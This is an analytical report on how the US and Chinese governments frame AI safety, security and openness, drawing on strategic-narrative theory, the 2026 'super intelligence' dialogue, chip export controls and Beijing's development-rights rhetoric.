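# How the United States and China Frame AI Safety and Openness, and What It Means for Cooperation

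## What a strategic narrative is, and what "safety" and "openness" can mean

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and each government has its own account of what the technology is for, where its dangers lie and who should write the rules. American officials talk mostly about leadership and winning a race, while Chinese officials talk more about economic development and cooperation open to every country. Political scientists call such accounts strategic narratives, and study them because they affect what a government's voters, companies and foreign partners will accept. Since 2024 the two governments have also held talks on the risks of AI, for which they need wording acceptable to both.

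### One dialogue, two names

Chinese President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States in late September 2026. He and President Donald Trump agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI and set up an incident channel, a line of communication for serious AI incidents. Each government published its own version of the agreement. A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), reproduced the key sentences of both, which are nearly parallel except in what they call the technology.

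| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the United States and China had also agreed to use the term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, announced talks on "artificial intelligence (AI)" and did not mention a change in terminology.

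A reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the discrepancy the same day. *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the spokesperson in English as saying that China takes the American position seriously and "respects the U.S. formulation". The Chinese original, which Zhao Chaoyi (2026) recorded for the state broadcaster in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, uses the word *tifa* (提法) for "formulation". A *tifa* is a set phrasing that Chinese officials choose with care. The ministry attributed this one only to the American side. The answer reads as a polite way to avoid saying whether Xi had agreed to anything.

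The two sides have kept using different terms for the subject of their dialogue. China's term, "AI", goes back at least to May 2026, when a Foreign Ministry spokesperson used it to describe an earlier understanding between the two leaders, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still promoting a dialogue on "superintelligence", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, discussed what the "China-US AI dialogue" should cover next.

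It is hard to judge how much the difference in wording matters. The two announcements have the same practical content, and the leaders reached an agreement despite disagreeing over the term. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a machine that far exceeds human abilities, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in his 2014 book of that title. Someone who knows that usage could take the American text for an agreement about a future system, and the Chinese text for one about today's chatbots and algorithms. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. If the two governments draw up a list of those incidents, it may matter whether they think they are listing accidents with AI or with superintelligence.

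### Narratives, frames and securitisation

The usual meaning of "strategic narrative" comes from *Strategic Narratives* (2013), by Alister Miskimmon, Ben O'Loughlin and Laura Roselle. In their account, political actors use such narratives to try to build a shared understanding of the past, present and future of international politics, and so shape how others behave at home and abroad. *Narratives of Tech Wars* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann, 2023) quotes the book's description of a narrative as a "tool for political actors to extend their influence, manage expectations" and alter the terms in which everyone else discusses a subject. A slogan can do some of this too, but a narrative also has a sequence, covering where things began, what is going wrong and how the story ought to end.

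Miskimmon and his co-authors sort these stories into three levels. The broadest describes the international system, meaning who the main powers are and how they relate. Xi offered such a narrative to Trump at the White House on 24 September, as reported in Chinese by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”* (2026). He described two great AI powers that compete but can do more by cooperating, and that should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against one another. National narratives concern a country's identity. Trump drew on one after the September meeting when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Issue narratives explain why a particular problem calls for a particular policy. Bessent used one when he defended the new dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".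 *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes both Bessent's words and Trump's remark about guardrails.

The levels can conflict, as they do here. A story about dangerous incidents supports a channel and probably some restraint, but a story about a nation that leads and must keep leading makes restraint look like giving up the lead.

The same work also divides the life of a narrative into formation, projection and reception. In formation, officials and politicians inside a government settle on a story. In projection, they tell it through speeches, fact sheets and the press. Reception is how audiences respond. The renaming of AI went through all three stages within weeks. Trump complained on social media that he disliked the term AI, and his officials said "Super Intelligence" throughout their briefing on the summit. Beijing "respected" the phrase without adopting it. American news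 outlets put it in quotation marks, and the headline of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) used the word "safety", which appears in neither of the official passages above. A handful of headlines is thin evidence. Surveys, or interviews with the officials concerned, would show much more about reception, the stage that researchers find hardest to observe.

Scholars disagree about how deliberate strategic narratives are. Lambach and colleagues describe one group that treats narratives as tools governments craft to win support and send signals, and another that focuses less on intention and more on how narratives affect the people who tell them. On the second view, a government that has described itself for years as the leader of a race will find some policies hard even to consider. The two views are compatible, and most cases in US-China relations seem to involve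 some of each.

A narrative is built from frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that stress some of its features and hide others. The communication scholar Robert Entman added in a much-cited 1993 article that a frame usually suggests what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge them and what to do. Berkowitz, for example, mentions a comparison between the incident channel and the Cold War "red telephone". This comparison presents the two countries as nuclear-armed adversaries and an AI incident as a sudden crisis between states that their leaders should resolve with a quick call. It leaves out the private companies that build the systems and would often be the first to know that something had gone wrong.

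Securitisation is a stronger move. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory. Someone with authority declares that something people value, such as the nation, faces a threat to its survival, and that the threat justifies exceptional measures beyond the ordinary rules of politics. The attempt succeeds, and the issue becomes a security issue, only if the audience accepts this. American export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, roughly follow this pattern, since officials use national security to justify an interference with trade that they would otherwise struggle to defend. This description leaves open whether the threat is real, because politicians sometimes securitise genuine threats.

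### Reading a narrative by setting, protagonists and plot

Applying the same method to many documents helps prevent researchers from picking quotations that fit a favourite theory about American or Chinese intentions. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) is the fullest attempt to do this for AI. It covers 81 official documents, including national strategies, white papers and policy reports, that the United States, China and the European Union published between 2016 and mid-2023. It analyses each document as a story with a setting, protagonists and a plot.

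Their 2023 pilot paper explains the coding. For setting, the researchers recorded whether officials described international relations as confrontational, competitive or cooperative. They also recorded whether officials presented AI mainly as an opportunity or a danger, expected it to transform relations between states, and treated it as an economic and social issue or a security one. For protagonists, they recorded the motives and actions that each power attributed to the other two. For plot, they recorded what a government wanted from AI and how it planned to get it, separating domestic measures such as research funding from international ones such as export controls and standard-setting. All three researchers tested a draft of the scheme on three documents, one from each power, revised it, and repeated the process on another three before coding the rest.

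China's 2017 national AI plan, issued by the State Council, can be read this way. Its statement that "AI has become a new focus of international competition" describes the setting. The "major developed countries" trying to seize the initiative are protagonists, and China's aim of becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 supplies the plot.

*Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* (Guenduez and Mettler, 2023) applies a statistical technique that groups words by how they occur together to the AI policies of 33 countries, followed by a close reading of the results. It finds six common narratives whose prominence varied by country and over time. This method can cover far more material than hand coding, which is slower but preserves who is cast as a rival and who as a partner. That information matters most when studying two competing powers.

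The American story, as Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues reconstruct it, takes place in a competitive and often confrontational world. The United States is the leader under challenge, and China is its main strategic competitor, a danger to American prosperity and security and to a "free and open" international order. Europe is a friendly partner, but a difficult one because of its regulations. In the plot, the United States tries to win the AI race, or at least not to lose it.

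China's narrative is also competitive, but it centres on economic and social change. Officials present AI as a historic opportunity for national modernisation and "rejuvenation", acknowledge some risks, and treat the United States, mostly by implication, as the leader China must catch and eventually pass. The goal is to become a global AI superpower by 2030. A second strand presents isolation as a danger and partnerships with poorer countries as a response to it. The EU has a minor part in both the American and Chinese narratives.

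Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues find that the three governments compete in several arenas rather than a single race, and that some arenas leave more room for cooperation than others. In their assessment, hardware, data and computing power carry the greatest risk of confrontation, particularly between the United States and China. The risk is lower in the competition for talent, though that competition is intense, and in research, where each side depends on the work of the others. On norms and standards, governments cooperate selectively while trying to isolate one another. One plausible reason for these differences is that a country can attract researchers with better salaries and laboratories, whereas an obvious way to get ahead in chips is to deny them to the other side.

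Bessent's plans for the new dialogue fit this map reasonably well, though one dialogue is only weak evidence for it. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which falls under norms and standards.

The study is a limited guide to late 2026 because its documents end in mid-2023, months after ChatGPT made AI a household subject and before Trump's second term. They are also formal documents, so a study built the same way would have missed the start of the "super intelligence" campaign, which was a social media post. The 81 documents provide evidence of how narratives were formed and projected, but almost none of how audiences received them or whether anyone was persuaded.

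China's texts present their own difficulties. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues note that they found China's lighter emphasis on military uses in *publicly accessible* documents, and China may publish less about the military side. Lambach and colleagues found that the 15 Chinese documents in the pilot almost never directly mentioned the United States or the EU, so they had to infer from context who the "major developed countries" were. That inference is usually safe, but it is the researchers' interpretation.

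The two publications also differ in tone. In 2023 the researchers judged that AI was "not fully securitized", called "arms race" a misnomer, and had the impression that official language was becoming more down-to-earth. In 2026 they wrote that their results reinforce expectations of an intensifying "AI race" between the United States and China. Both judgements can be right, because states may compete fiercely for leadership without building up weapons against each other. But the newer judgement is not based on newer documents. It probably reflects, in part, the American texts, since the pilot reported detailed results only for China.

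### *Anquan*: one word for safety and security

The pilot used English translations of several Chinese documents, made by research groups at Georgetown and Stanford universities. This matters because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, the prevention of accidents and unintended harm, and security, protection against enemies. A translator has to choose between the two English words.

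China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the September agreement, uses *anquan* in phrases that make equal sense in English with "safety" or "security". Its author praises the new dialogue as a platform on which the two countries can manage *anquan* risks in AI, proposes that they improve systems for assessing *anquan* risk, and hopes for a barrier to protect the *anquan* development of AI worldwide. The dangers listed in the commentary don't settle which meaning is intended, since they range from biased algorithms and leaks of personal data to disinformation and deliberate misuse.

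Compounds and context usually tell Chinese speakers whether *anquan* means safety or security. For example, *shipin anquan* is food safety and *guojia anquan* is national security. Specialists can use separate terms when they need the distinction. In its Chinese texts, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses *he anquan* for nuclear safety and *he anbao* for nuclear security. Everyday official usage is looser, and Chinese officials called the Nuclear Security Summits of the 2010s *he anquan* summits.

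Chinese writing on AI mostly uses the general word, which covers both safety and security, so some distinctions that English speakers argue over are lost. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, commentators in English saw a shift in priorities toward crime and hostile states and away from other harms, but the two names are usually translated into Chinese the same way.

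The difference between safety and security matters for cooperation largely because it changes the role of the other side. Two rivals can both want to prevent an accident, and each gains if the other does so too. Security measures are aimed at adversaries, which for American officials often include China, and for Chinese officials the United States. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a Chinese proposal to work together on AI *anquan* may reach Washington as an offer to prevent accidents or as an adversary's offer to discuss defences against adversaries, depending on the translator's choice. Some of the suspicion between the two governments would remain even with a perfect translation, but it is worth checking the original word before using an English text to judge what Beijing cares about.

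### Four meanings of openness

"Openness" is ambiguous in both English and Chinese. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi said that China was ready to be "more open" and called for a "symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo performance by one country, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). A software developer, a chip salesman and a diplomat from a small country could each welcome that statement and expect different things from it.

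A developer would take "openness" to mean open weights, where anyone may download, run and modify a model's trained parameters. Once a company publishes the weights, it cannot in practice undo the release, because it has no way to recall the copies. Publishing them also reveals less than people often suppose, since the company can keep its training data and methods secret.

Open science is the older ideal that researchers publish their methods and results, share data and code, and move freely between countries. A laboratory can practise it without releasing any finished models. Lambach and colleagues point out that AI development depends in practice on considerable exchange among experts across borders. Chinese planning documents encourage such exchange in places. The Ministry of Education wanted students to go to countries that excel in AI, and a 2021 five-year plan called for international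 open-source communities and platforms.

Openness can mean open markets, with chips, models and AI services traded across borders. The United States restricts this trade through export controls, and Chinese writers object. The commentary in China Economic Net complains, without naming a country, that technological and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone. The objections are partly self-interested, since the State Council's 2017 plan aimed to spread Chinese technical standards abroad along with Chinese products.

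The diplomat would take "openness" to mean that all states should have a say in how the world governs AI. Chinese foreign policy often uses the word this way. A Foreign Ministry paper of 2021 asked governments to keep to "openness and inclusiveness", and another opposed "exclusive groups", presumably meaning coalitions of the United States and its allies. *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao Jia, 2026) reports that a ministry spokeswoman, asked in June 2026 about the danger of rival blocs, said AI should not become a domain of confrontation among major powers. A government can sincerely favour open rule-making and still keep its models, data and domestic market closed.

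American officials use "openness" in their own sense, to mean the "free and open" international order that Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found in the US documents. This order combines open markets with liberal political values, and the officials portray China as the threat to it. Each government therefore accuses the other of endangering openness, with some justification. Washington can point to a Chinese political system that controls information, and Beijing can point to export controls and clubs that it cannot join.

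## How the US government presents AI

American officials argue that the open order they value depends on their own country leading in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes a spring 2026 social media post by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" would come from allowing some other country to set the global standard. The post condenses a stronger argument that officials of both parties have made since 2022.

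### Why a lead might count as safety

The US government's argument starts from the claim that advanced AI gives lasting power to whoever develops it first. In September 2026, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*), and that there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). The reasoning is that AI systems can help design better AI systems, so a leading country might keep extending its lead until nobody could catch up. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, calls this outcome "decisive strategic advantage", the term used in Biden-era Washington. A milder version of the argument, which doesn't depend on AI improving itself, is that the country whose chips and models the world builds on will write the technical standards and collect most of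 the profit, much as the United States did with the internet.

Officials then argue that an authoritarian state would misuse such power. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI to strengthen their military, intelligence, and surveillance capabilities". Officials have evidence of misuse from Xinjiang. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the Commerce Department blacklisted SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese AI companies for their part in the repression of Muslim minorities there. No Chinese court or opposition party could stop the government from using better AI for more repression.

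If both claims are true, keeping the United States ahead prevents one very bad outcome, so officials conclude that leadership is itself a safety policy. The leading country can also write the tests that other countries adopt, and it can pause work on a dangerous system because no rival is about to overtake it.

The conclusion is the weak point, because the first two claims show that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, not that an American lead would be safe. An accident in a Californian laboratory would be just as bad for the people it harmed as one in China. In the previous section's terms, the argument is mostly about security and needs something more to cover safety. The Biden administration tried to add that through domestic rules, while the Trump administration has mostly relied on the companies.

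### Safe, secure, trustworthy and ahead

The Biden administration started with chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a September 2022 speech that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough for advanced chips and "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, introduced chip controls on China.

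BIS justified the controls on the grounds that China might use the chips to build weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. When it closed loopholes a year later, it again described the chips as "critical for military advantage", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. In April 2023, Sullivan answered Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade" by saying the measures covered a narrow slice of technology.

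The administration's public case for the controls was narrower than the internal reasoning Transformer describes. Transformer reports that some of the push for controls came from a belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, was coming and that the first country to build it would keep its advantage permanently. It also quotes Axios reporters who found in January 2025 that officials had "calculated" every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The BIS notices covered missiles and surveillance but contained very little about AGI. That gap may have made the administration somewhat less credible in Beijing, where officials could see that the controls reached well beyond military buyers.

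Biden added domestic rules on 30 October 2023 with an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. It required companies training the largest models, those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report their work to the government and share their safety test results, but it gave officials no power to block a release. The order also committed the government to promoting safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", wording that would seem out of place in the texts that followed. Within days, the administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test models and develop testing methods.

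The title of President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 lists American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and AI's "safety, security, and trustworthiness" as goals. Biden warned in it that the country risked losing ground to competitors unless it acted with "responsible speed". His officials wanted to move fast, and they thought safeguards would help because soldiers and customers would not use systems they could not trust.

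The administration's last major step turned the link between leadership and safety into a licensing rule. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide system of licences. Close allies would face few limits, most countries would face caps, and China would get almost nothing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the purpose as keeping AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". A foreign data centre wanting large numbers of American chips would therefore have had to accept American security rules. The rule is the best example of what officials mean when they say that a leader can spread its standards. The next administration abandoned it before most of it took effect, so it was never properly tested.

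### From safety to dominance

Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on his first day in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed a replacement that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

Vance explained the change to foreign governments on 11 February in Paris, at the third in a series of summits that Britain had started in 2023 to discuss AI safety. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that heavy regulation would kill a young industry and protect the large companies already in it. He spent one sentence saying that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window". He was at least as severe on authoritarian states as Biden's officials, warning governments that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation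 to an authoritarian master". The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed.

The speech kept the case against China but dropped the domestic safeguards Biden had attached to it. The same pattern followed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

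Much of the institute's work continued under CAISI. Biden's 2024 memorandum had made the institute the main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, and Lutnick gave CAISI the same job, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told CAISI to assess the AI systems of adversaries, which led to its tests of Chinese models, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Unlike the British institute's new name, CAISI's contains neither "safety" nor "security". It does contain "standards", the word Bessent would later use in his post about the real threat to AI safety.

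The White House set out the new account most fully in its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published on 23 July 2025. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is racing other countries for "global dominance" in AI. *Winning the Race* argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and it compares the task to winning the space race. The plan recommends more than 90 actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

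In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, the political scientist Davutoğlu calls the plan "classic technonationalism", in which a state treats technology as an instrument of national power. She finds little in it on ethical risk outside national security. That seems right about the plan's emphasis but slightly unfair to its contents, which include recommendations for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on keeping AI systems under control. The plan also asks for a stronger system of evaluations and tells the government to stay at the forefront of testing frontier models for national security risks. Those passages could have come from the Biden administration, but the plan drops any suggestion that companies might have to do things they don't want to do. Trump made that position explicit in a December 2025 order against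 state AI laws, which declared that to win the race American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

The comparison with the space race is also imperfect because that race had a clear endpoint, the Moon landing, which the United States reached in July 1969. Nobody in the administration has said what would count as finishing the AI race, and a country that achieves dominance has to keep defending it.

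### Two audiences in 2026

Bessent became the main American voice on AI and China during 2026, and he adjusted his tone to his listeners. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He made the September remark about there being no day after tomorrow at an event hosted by Breitbart, a right-wing news site.

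On 10 November Bessent spoke much more diplomatically to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. He said the American objective was "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Sullivan had used almost the same words in 2023. Bessent said the two countries would have to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", and he wanted human judgment kept "firmly in command of this technology". He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported.

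Bessent's two speeches are consistent if he thinks that the United States must stay ahead and that the leading country should also talk to its rival about accidents. But few people hear both, and a Chinese official who reads the Breitbart remarks has good reason to wonder how seriously to take the later speech.

On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the start of an "era". Trump wanted to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On the same day, the White House presented an accord with AI companies, which Trump praised as "morally binding". Vance said on that occasion that the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them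 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

If Politico is right, "superintelligence" was an odd choice of word, because people who want to rein in AI use it for what they fear. Trump seems to have noticed some of this. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on 4 December, and "we have to be a little bit careful with that." *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI", although Trump had called people who avoided the new term "the enemy".

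Trump's clearest statement on AI rules came on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". The Turkish state news agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) gives the adjective as "globalist" instead of "robust".

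If Trump said "robust", he was rejecting strong rules from any source, including Congress, whereas "globalist" would limit his objection to rules that other countries might impose on the United States and leave room for American ones. "Globalist" seems likelier because he was addressing foreign leaders and went on to promise that "we won't allow that to happen". EconoTimes also took him to mean global regulation in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Either way, he was rejecting common rules and did not rule out cooperation. According to China's Foreign Ministry, he called for cooperation on super intelligence when he met Xi.

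### Deny the chips or sell them

Trump's officials agree that America must win the AI race but disagree about how. Some want to keep advanced chips from China, while others want everyone, including Chinese developers, to depend on American technology. The Action Plan contains both positions. It describes denying computing power to adversaries as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security", and it calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack", from chips to standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance.

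Supporters of denying China advanced chips argue that computing power is the scarcest ingredient in frontier models and the one that the United States and its allies control, so each chip sold to China shortens the American lead. Supporters of sales answer that a ban hands China's huge market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, who will use the revenue to catch up. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, also supports sales.

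The dispute over chip sales rests on a disagreement about what AI will become. If a machine that confers permanent advantage is a few years away, having the most computing power until then matters most, and selling chips to a rival is reckless. If AI is a long commercial contest, like the one over smartphones, market share matters more. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who favors sales, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. The White House has since renamed AI after something more powerful than AGI. The new name does not appear to have settled the argument, and AI's progress during 2026 has made Krishnan's view look premature.

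Policy has swung between the two positions. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. In January 2026 it loosened the controls on China itself. BIS would now judge licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Among other conditions, exporters had to show that American buyers had enough supply, have an independent laboratory test every shipment before it left the United States, and list remote users based in China. On 31 May BIS tightened the controls slightly, with guidance that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for their operations abroad, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

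The largest swing back toward denial came in November, with a new rule covering Chinese companies that got round the controls by renting time on American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H200 chips, which is small for a modern data centre. The rule also requires licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide system, while tightening the part of his policy that concerned China.

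BIS justified the restrictions in the president's vocabulary, writing that they would make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). In 2022 the bureau had stressed what the Chinese military might do with the chips. By 2026 it said it wanted to prevent the training of advanced models, which is close to what Biden's officials reportedly thought in private.

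This may be due more to events than to a change of mind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after reports of his relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the accusation a smear. Business Standard reports that the affair weakened the most influential advocate of chip sales and encouraged members of Congress who want stricter controls. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, even suggested that BIS had not written the rule itself, though this is one outsider's inference. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that he would not let anyone stifle the technology.

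### Spending the lead

A lead in AI makes the world safer only if someone uses it to be careful. If American companies were six months ahead of their Chinese rivals, they could use some of that time to test a worrying model before releasing it, or use all of it to get nine months ahead. Officials who believe that nothing else matters if China catches up have little reason to recommend such testing. Similarly, Trump explained in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

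During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent told CNBC that keeping the US lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails at all. He said the government's job was to find the point that allowed the most innovation with the highest level of safety (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On this view, caution works only if the leading country adopts it, because the leader can bring others along but will ignore a country that is behind.

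The claim about Beijing's motives is hard to test. China did agree to talks while it was behind, but the two governments had already discussed AI in 2024, and Chinese leaders have their own reasons to want AI under control, so the talks might have happened without an American lead. The second part of the reply, about balance, is reasonable but would be more convincing if officials said what they would give up for safety. None of the main texts, from Biden's order to the Action Plan, specifies a level of danger at which the government would ask American companies to stop and lose some of the lead.

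The size of the American lead matters too. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that export controls have slowed China but are "only postponing the inevitable", because China has skilled engineers and will eventually get the computing power. They estimated that Chinese systems matched the best American ones "some number of months later". A few months would be enough to test one model thoroughly, but probably not to solve an open research problem about controlling a far more capable one. Brundage and Werner accept that the United States should compete hard, but conclude that it should also use the time to agree on safeguards with China and reassure Beijing that American leadership does not threaten its hold on power.

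The officials' reply does not address a further problem, which is competition among American companies. An American laboratory that paused for three months would still be ahead of its Chinese competitors, but it could fall behind other American laboratories. Only the government could ask all of them to slow down together, and the present administration has chosen to leave the matter to an accord that binds them morally.

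## How the Chinese government presents AI

When Chinese officials discuss AI, they start with the countries that would fall behind the leader. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and warned of a "new historical injustice". He did not name the old injustice, but his audience, which included representatives of more than 100 countries, would have understood which one he meant. The countries that industrialised first went on to colonise or coerce many of those that had not, and Chinese schools teach the century after the Opium Wars as one of national humiliation.

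### The right to develop

Chinese officials treat access to AI as a right, reasoning that if AI matters as much to this century as electricity did to the last, countries without it will stay poorer than they need to be. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026), Guo said that every country was entitled to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development".

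The word "independent" matters because a country that relies on foreign AI can suddenly lose access to it. In June 2026 the US government abruptly suspended foreign access to a powerful model from the American company Anthropic over concerns about its cyberattack abilities, and later eased the restriction. HSToday's *Beijing's Campaign to Define the AI Age*, an opinion piece by Michael Varga, the founder of an American security company, calls the concerns legitimate but concedes that the episode gave Beijing a visible example of the dependence it had described for years.

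Chinese officials also argue that a few rich countries should not write the rules for a technology that affects everyone. They want countries to make those rules mainly through the United Nations (UN), where small states have the same vote in the General Assembly as large ones.

The last part of the argument is that a government that alone decides what threatens it can call any competitor's progress a threat. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He can find examples in American policy. The November rule on chips requires licences for sales to Brazil and Indonesia, which are not adversaries of the United States, and Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" sounds more like a plan to gain market share than a defence against missiles.

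The word "overstretching" implies that some restrictions are justified, but Xi gave no test for identifying them. China also restricts exports on national security grounds, as it did with rare earths in 2025, and as a nuclear-armed party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it accepts that states do not have equal rights to every technology. If an AI model could help a small group make a biological weapon, someone would have to decide who may have the model. Beijing can fairly reply that governments should decide this together, but the UN is slow and AI companies release new models every few weeks.

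### From catching up to sharing

The State Council wrote its 2017 plan mainly for officials and companies at home, and it emphasizes competition throughout. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and lead the world by 2030, when its core AI industry should be worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts that industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, so China passed the 2030 target five years early if officials still count the same companies as "core".

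Chinese diplomats now describe the 2017 plan differently. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in December 2024 that the plan showed China's early attention to the "dual nature" of AI and the need to minimise its risks. Both points are in the plan, but Fu did not mention its target for 2030.

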